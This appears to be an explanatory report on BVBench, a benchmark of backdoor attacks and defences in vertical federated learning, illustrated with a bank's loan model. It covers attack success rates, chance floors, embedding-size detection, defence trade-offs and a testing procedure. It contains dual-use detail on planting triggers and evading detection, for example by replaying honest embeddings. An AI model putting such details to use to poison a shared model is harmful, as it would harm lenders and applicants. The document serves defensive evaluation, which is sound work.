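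These conclusions follow from the definitions, not from experiments. They would reassure a company whose partners know nothing about the task, but they shouldn't reassure the bank, because in the loan threat model the firm may know the task and some of the labels.

Zhao and colleagues also describe how an attacker could work within their rules. The attacker would sort its records into groups, plant a different trigger for each group, and try each trigger after deployment to learn what it does. With two classes, it would need only two triggers. None of the nine attacks works this way yet.

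The experiments relax the strict threat model by giving each attack the labels it requires. The results below therefore show what attackers can do with knowledge that some of them would lack.

### What the success rate counts

BVBench calculates the attack success rate for a target class t as

ASR(t) = (1/C) Σ_c (share of class c records that the model assigns to t when they carry the trigger)

where C is the number of classes. Each class counts equally, however many records it has. The sum includes class t itself, whose records the model should assign to t anyway. Zhao and colleagues then average the results over all the targets.

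This creates a *chance floor*. Any model whose predictions don't depend on the attacker's target has an average success rate of 1/C across the C possible targets, because each record's prediction counts as a success for exactly one of them. For example, a three-class model that classifies every record correctly and ignores the trigger assigns only one class of records to each target, so its success rate is 33.33 per cent for each. A broken model that assigns every record to class 3 scores 0 for the first two targets and 100 for the third, which also averages 33.33 per cent.

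An average success rate of 33.33 per cent on Vehicle may mean that the attack had no effect, or that it worked perfectly for one target and failed for the other two. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to look at each target separately.

### Attack results

The table gives average success rates as percentages. BackSplitVFL, like LMP and PMP, puts its trigger in the embedding and needs several known records of the target class. LFBA and BAEVFL, which targets encrypted systems, put their triggers in the raw features.

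| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance floor* | 10.00 | 25.00 | 5.56 | 20.00 | 33.33 | 50.00 |
| BackSplitVFL | 88.04 | 100.00 | 72.11 | 98.84 | 87.61 | 82.04 |
| BAEVFL | 68.11 | 27.52 | 5.56 | 27.85 | 33.33 | 69.95 |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 15.49 | 7.92 | 5.31 | 20.38 | 36.64 | 49.86 |
| BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | 57.19 | 26.23 | 6.76 | 73.60 | 93.27 | 99.15 |
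| Replay and generation (Qiu and colleagues) | 64.12 | 38.93 | 7.82 | 28.75 | 89.56 | 96.30 |
| LFBA | 26.33 | 21.08 | 7.86 | 78.37 | 95.06 | 98.36 |
| VILLAIN | 9.99 | 15.10 | 0.04 | 26.34 | 40.87 | 55.27 |
| LMP | 92.04 | 69.35 | 36.36 | 58.30 | 96.19 | 99.97 |
| PMP | 49.59 | 29.84 | 42.46 | 32.89 | 90.60 | 94.30 |

Several attacks did much worse on CIFAR-10 in BVBench than in their original papers. VILLAIN fell from 98.7 per cent to the chance level, Naseri and colleagues' attack from at least 85 to 15, and Xuan and colleagues' from 95 to 57. Part of the difference arises because BVBench averages over every target, while earlier papers often reported one or a few. The settings also differed. For example, Bai and colleagues tested VILLAIN with a different optimiser, a learning rate ten times higher and a deeper top model. VILLAIN's poor result is more believable because tests by He and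 Chang also found its label inference close to guessing on CIFAR-10.

Some rates are well below the floor, such as 0.04 per cent for VILLAIN on KUHAR, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain them. The attacker may have chosen training records from the wrong class, in which case the trigger would move records towards that class and away from the intended target. The benchmark would count such a trigger as a failure, but the trigger could still cause wrong predictions.

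The attack by Qiu and colleagues shows how much the chance level matters when interpreting an attack success rate (ASR). With C classes, the chance level is 1/C. The last column gives the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess, (ASR − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C).

| Dataset | Classes | Success (%) | Excess over chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 2 | 96.30 | 93 |
| Vehicle | 3 | 89.56 | 84 |
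| Satellite | 4 | 38.93 | 19 |
| PTB-XL | 5 | 28.75 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64.12 | 60 |
| KUHAR | 18 | 7.82 | 2 |

The attack achieved almost nothing on KUHAR. Across the five realistic datasets, it grew weaker as the number of classes increased, which agrees with the original finding that more classes make the attack harder. The datasets also differ in size, type of data and number of parties, so the number of classes may not fully explain this. The benchmark also gives a single result for the attack, which has three versions that each require different knowledge.

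Zhao and colleagues conclude that VFL backdoor attacks are much less effective than earlier work suggested, and that none is consistently strong. This is a fair summary of the results on KUHAR and Satellite, but not for data like the bank's. On NUS-WIDE, which has two classes, five of the nine attacks succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time. The same five reached at least 89 per cent on Vehicle. BackSplitVFL reached at least 72 per cent on every dataset.

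The attacks were also harder to notice on these two datasets, where all nine left main-task accuracy within one percentage point of normal. On KUHAR, five attacks reduced it by more than 20 points, and VILLAIN reduced it from 62.93% to 12.43%. A bank would probably reject a model with such low accuracy before using it to make loans.

### The advantage of a common target

On Satellite, almost every attack succeeded most often when the target was the largest class. Zhao and colleagues then made each attacker plant backdoors for all four classes at once, with the same total number of known labels. BackSplitVFL still succeeded every time for the largest class but failed completely for the other three.

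Those four results would average 25 per cent, the same as chance. For the loan model, averaging could hide a serious backdoor. Most borrowers repay, so the class the firm wants is also the largest. A test that averages the results for "repaid" and "defaulted" could report 50 per cent for an attack that gets every paying applicant approved.

When an attack targets the largest class, a high success rate doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. The model may assign any unusual embedding to that class, even if it wasn't trained on the trigger. The tester can check this by sending the same trigger to a model trained without the attack.

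### Changes from one epoch to the next

In one run on Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero within two consecutive epochs (passes through the training data) and returned to 100 per cent two epochs later. The results also varied with the random starting values.

A tester who scored only the final model could therefore report either extreme. The instability hinders the attacker, who doesn't decide when training stops. But it gives the bank little protection, because a backdoor missing from the current model may return after the next retraining.

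### The value of correct labels

Zhao and colleagues varied the quality of the labels available to LFBA, the attack that groups records by their gradients. On the Vehicle dataset, reducing label quality by 20 per cent could lower the success rate by more than 25 per cent, so preventing label inference can weaken some attacks. However, LFBA failed on Satellite even with perfect labels, which means that a failed attack doesn't show that the labels were safe.

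LFBA's label inference worked well on Vehicle but poorly on Satellite and PTB-XL. Yet the attack succeeded 78 per cent of the time on PTB-XL. The overall quality of the inferred labels may be a poor predictor of the attack's success, since a backdoor needs only enough correctly labelled records to link the trigger to the target.

### Two attackers

On NUS-WIDE, two malicious parties targeting the same class succeeded considerably more often than one attacker alone, but two targeting different classes interfered with each other. The defences gave little protection against two attackers with the same target. When the targets differed, VFLIP could suppress one attacker's backdoor and make the other's more effective.

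*Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks* (2025) studies attackers who agree on which records to poison and each add one part of the trigger. In the experiments, collusion affected how well the attack worked, and the method succeeded much more often than recent VFL backdoor attacks at the same main-task accuracy.

Cooperation between the payment firm and a phone company would therefore be a separate threat to the bank, and testing one attacker at a time would underestimate it.

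### Effective attacks were easy to detect

BVBench measures how ordinary an embedding looks by its largest number, ignoring the sign. Let q be the share of training embeddings from the same party whose largest number is no greater. The stealthiness score is

S = min(1, 2(1 − q))

The largest absolute value in the embedding (0.3, −1.8, 0.9) is 1.8. If 95 per cent of the party's training embeddings have a largest absolute value of 1.8 or less, the score is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, which is suspicious. If only 40 per cent do, the formula gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the score is capped at 1.

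Zhao and colleagues then measured how well the score separates attacked records from honest ones using ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked record looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The ROC-AUC was close to 1 for effective attacks and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. The bank wouldn't need to know an applicant's true class, because scores calculated without labels agreed closely with scores that used them.

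BackSplitVFL keeps its trigger below the largest value found in any clean embedding, but it was still easy to detect. That largest value is already extreme, so a check that flags anything above the 99th percentile catches the attacked embeddings. The check would also flag about 100 of every 10,000 honest applicants, which is manageable for a lender.

This is probably the most useful result for the bank, since the check needs only one number per embedding and no model of the other parties' data. But none of the nine attackers tried to evade it. The check measures only size, so it should do worst against a firm that replays a real customer's embedding or, like the VeFIT attacker, stays close to its honest ones. A firm could also send large embeddings from the first day of training, so that large ones become normal. BVBench does not include the newer backdoor attack that Li, Ma and colleagues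 present as stealthy in *Silent Poisoning*, or the attack in *VTarbel*, which is aimed at systems that already have detectors.

### Defence results

A defence can stop the model from making the attacker's chosen prediction, but the model may still make a wrong one. *Utility recovery* therefore measures whether the model classifies attacked records correctly. BVBench measures both recovery and main-task accuracy with *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a model can't score well by ignoring a rare class.

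The table shows results for the two datasets with the fewest classes, averaged over all nine attacks and all targets. Recovery and main-task accuracy are macro-F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Defence | Vehicle, main task | Vehicle, ASR | Vehicle, recovery | NUS-WIDE, main task | NUS-WIDE, ASR | NUS-WIDE, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.70 | 73.68 | 35.66 | 78.08 | 82.80 | 49.36 |
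| VFLIP | 22.44 | 33.62 | 21.30 | 41.94 | 50.00 | 41.94 |
| VFLMonitor | 62.52 | 29.03 | 31.79 | 76.74 | 60.11 | 73.24 |
| UBD | 83.13 | 72.05 | 31.56 | 76.86 | 72.46 | 59.03 |
| GBD | 81.10 | 37.61 | 32.06 | 74.02 | 71.76 | 47.85 |
| Gradient pruning | 84.69 | 67.31 | 39.68 | 78.71 | 79.07 | 53.22 |
| Gradient noise | 82.71 | 57.22 | 53.69 | 75.93 | 54.42 | 71.56 |
| Embedding normalisation | 84.66 | 73.75 | 42.50 | 76.73 | 54.02 | 68.31 |
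| Embedding dropout | 84.57 | 75.41 | 41.99 | 78.65 | 78.42 | 54.84 |

On Vehicle, VFLMonitor cuts the attack success rate from 73.68 to 29.03 per cent, but main-task accuracy falls from 83.70 to 62.52 per cent, so the defence harms honest predictions even when nobody is attacking. Recovery also falls, from 35.66 without any defence to 31.79, which means the model classifies the attacked records slightly worse than before. The attack success rate is below the chance floor, which suggests that the defence moves records away from the attacker's target without returning them to the right class.

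VFLIP's results on NUS-WIDE are more extreme. Its average F1 score was 41.94 both with and without the trigger, and the attack's success rate was exactly 50.00. A model that gives every record the same answer would get these scores. If 72 per cent of the records belong to the class it chooses, its F1 score is 2 × 0.72 / 1.72, or 0.84, for that class and zero for the other, an average of 0.42. The fall in the success rate from 82.80 to 50.00 is therefore not evidence of how well VFLIP recognises attacks.

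On KUHAR, VFLIP reduced the attack's success rate more than any other defence, from 20.48 to 6.18 per cent, but main-task accuracy fell from 62.81 to 0.31 per cent. GBD kept main-task accuracy at 59.98 per cent but reduced the attack's success rate only to 15.23 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no existing defence preserves accuracy, stops attacks and recovers the correct predictions. This is true over all five datasets, but three defences came fairly close on NUS-WIDE. VFLMonitor, gradient noise and embedding normalisation each reduced main-task accuracy by about two points or less, and raised recovery from 49 to between 68 and 73. The attack success rate was within five points of the chance floor with noise or normalisation.

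Gradient noise also had the best recovery on Vehicle, at 53.69, and lowered main-task accuracy by one point. On PTB-XL, it lowered main-task accuracy from 41.86 to 14.24. The right amount of noise depends on the size of the gradients, which differs between tasks, so a bank can't copy the setting from another system.

Here too, results differed between targets in ways the averages did not show. On Satellite, VFLIP reduced the attack's success rate to below 10 per cent for three classes but raised it for the largest class. A loan model whose defence failed in this way would approve more applicants, including those who had paid the firm.

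### How far to trust the benchmark

BVBench is a single preprint, and no other group has yet repeated its results. Zhao and colleagues had to rewrite several methods that had no usable published code. They contacted the original authors when their results didn't match, but some differences remain. For example, Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP with four parties and reported about 80 per cent accuracy on NUS-WIDE, using a plain measure of accuracy. BVBench reports good detection by VFLIP on Vehicle, which has only two parties, so its version of VFLIP can't be using the published voting rule.

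Every method is tested on the same system, but the comparison is still partly unfair because most methods use the settings that suited CIFAR-10 even on other datasets. Where a paper gave no settings, the researchers searched for good ones on CIFAR-10 and used them everywhere. A real attacker would adapt its trigger to its own data, and a bank would adjust its defence, so a low score shows only that a method fails without adjustment.

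The benchmark covers only neural networks that assign each record to one class. It leaves out boosted trees, which many lenders use, and attacks that don't plant a backdoor, such as dominating inputs, the triggerless attack and VeFIT. None of the datasets concerns credit, but their features divide naturally between parties, which makes them better evidence than photographs cut in half.

### Comparison with VFLAIR and MARS-VFL

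VFLAIR, the 2024 library by Zou and colleagues, covers a wider range of threats but fewer backdoors. Of its 11 attacks, six infer labels, two reconstruct features, two reduce the model's accuracy and one is a targeted backdoor. The security tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and NUS-WIDE, mainly with two parties.

Zou and colleagues found that a trainable top model was less vulnerable than a fixed one. Systems were also less vulnerable when the parties updated their models five times between exchanges instead of once. Adding noise was among the more effective defences overall, which fits its good results on NUS-WIDE in BVBench. MID, the defence that ranked highest on NUS-WIDE, limits how much information the embeddings carry. BVBench doesn't include MID, so its effect on newer backdoors remains unclear.

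VFLAIR combines attack performance and main-task accuracy in a single Defence Capability Score:

DCS = 1 / (1 + √(½·AP² + ½·(MP − MP*)²))

AP is the attack's performance, MP is accuracy with the defence and MP* is accuracy without it. A perfect defence scores 1. As a rough illustration, the Vehicle results from BVBench would give VFLMonitor 0.80, gradient noise 0.71 and no defence 0.66. The score would favour VFLMonitor even though noise preserved far more main-task accuracy and recovered many more correct predictions. It leaves out recovery and treats zero as the ideal attack performance, even when an attack would score above zero by chance.

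*MARS-VFL*, from 2025, focuses on realistic data from practical applications where the parties hold different features. It evaluates efficiency, robustness and security, but Zhao and colleagues say its coverage of backdoor attacks and defences is limited. BVBench takes the KUHAR and PTB-XL datasets from it. A bank could use VFLAIR to test for label leakage, *MARS-VFL* for efficiency and general robustness, and BVBench for backdoors, but the bank would still have to test its own system.

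### A test procedure for the loan system

The bank cannot run these tests alone, because it doesn't have the firm's features. The two companies can hire an independent tester to play the attacker on the firm's machines. If the firm refuses, the bank can split off some of its own data, such as card transactions, and treat it as a partner's, though the results will be rougher.

1. Rebuild the system as it will run, with the same models, optimiser, number of parties and proportion of defaulters. Keep the test records out of training, and don't balance the classes by copying records.

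2. Run each attack with three levels of knowledge: no labels, the 50 labels per class in the loan threat model, and all the labels. The last level shows what would happen if label inference improved.

3. Choose attacks that work in different ways. A reasonable set would be BackSplitVFL and LMP for triggers in the embedding, Xuan and colleagues' attack for triggers in the raw features, and replay and the triggerless attack for cheating that begins after training. Add one attack designed to get past the bank's own defence.

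4. Allow every attack and defence the same number of trials to find good settings, using records set aside for this purpose. Then fix the settings before the final test.

5. Train the system with and without the attack, and score each version with and without the defence. Send the trigger to the untampered model as well, to find out how often it produces an approval by itself.

6. Repeat everything with at least five random starting values, and score the last ten epochs of each run. If the system has several passive parties, let two of them attack together.

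The success rate should count only applicants who defaulted, because approving a good borrower is not a success for the attacker. The sample must also be large enough for a precise estimate. With 200 triggered applications, a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

Suppose the test produces these averages. In the two rows with an attack, the defaulters carry the trigger and the good borrowers do not.

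| | Defaulters approved (%) | Good borrowers approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 15 | 90 |
| Attack, no defence | 80 | 90 |
| No attack, with defence | 12 | 80 |
| Attack, with defence | 25 | 80 |

The attack success rate is 80 per cent, but the model would have approved 15 per cent of these defaulters anyway, so the attack adds 65 percentage points. The defence cuts the success rate to 25 per cent. Because there are only two classes, every defaulter the model rejects is classified correctly, so recovery rises from 20 to 75 per cent. However, the defence also denies loans to one in nine of the good borrowers who would otherwise have received one. The second column is needed because, without it, a defence that refused every applicant would look perfect.

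The written results should include:

- the attacker's knowledge, the number of labels it had and the settings of every method;
- the success rate for each target class, next to the rate without an attack and the number of records tested;
- main-task accuracy and recovery, with and without the defence;
- the share of attacks the defence detects and the share of honest applicants it flags;
- the average, the spread and the attacker's best result over all runs and epochs;
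- the effect on applicants with unusual records;
- the extra time and data exchange that the defence requires.
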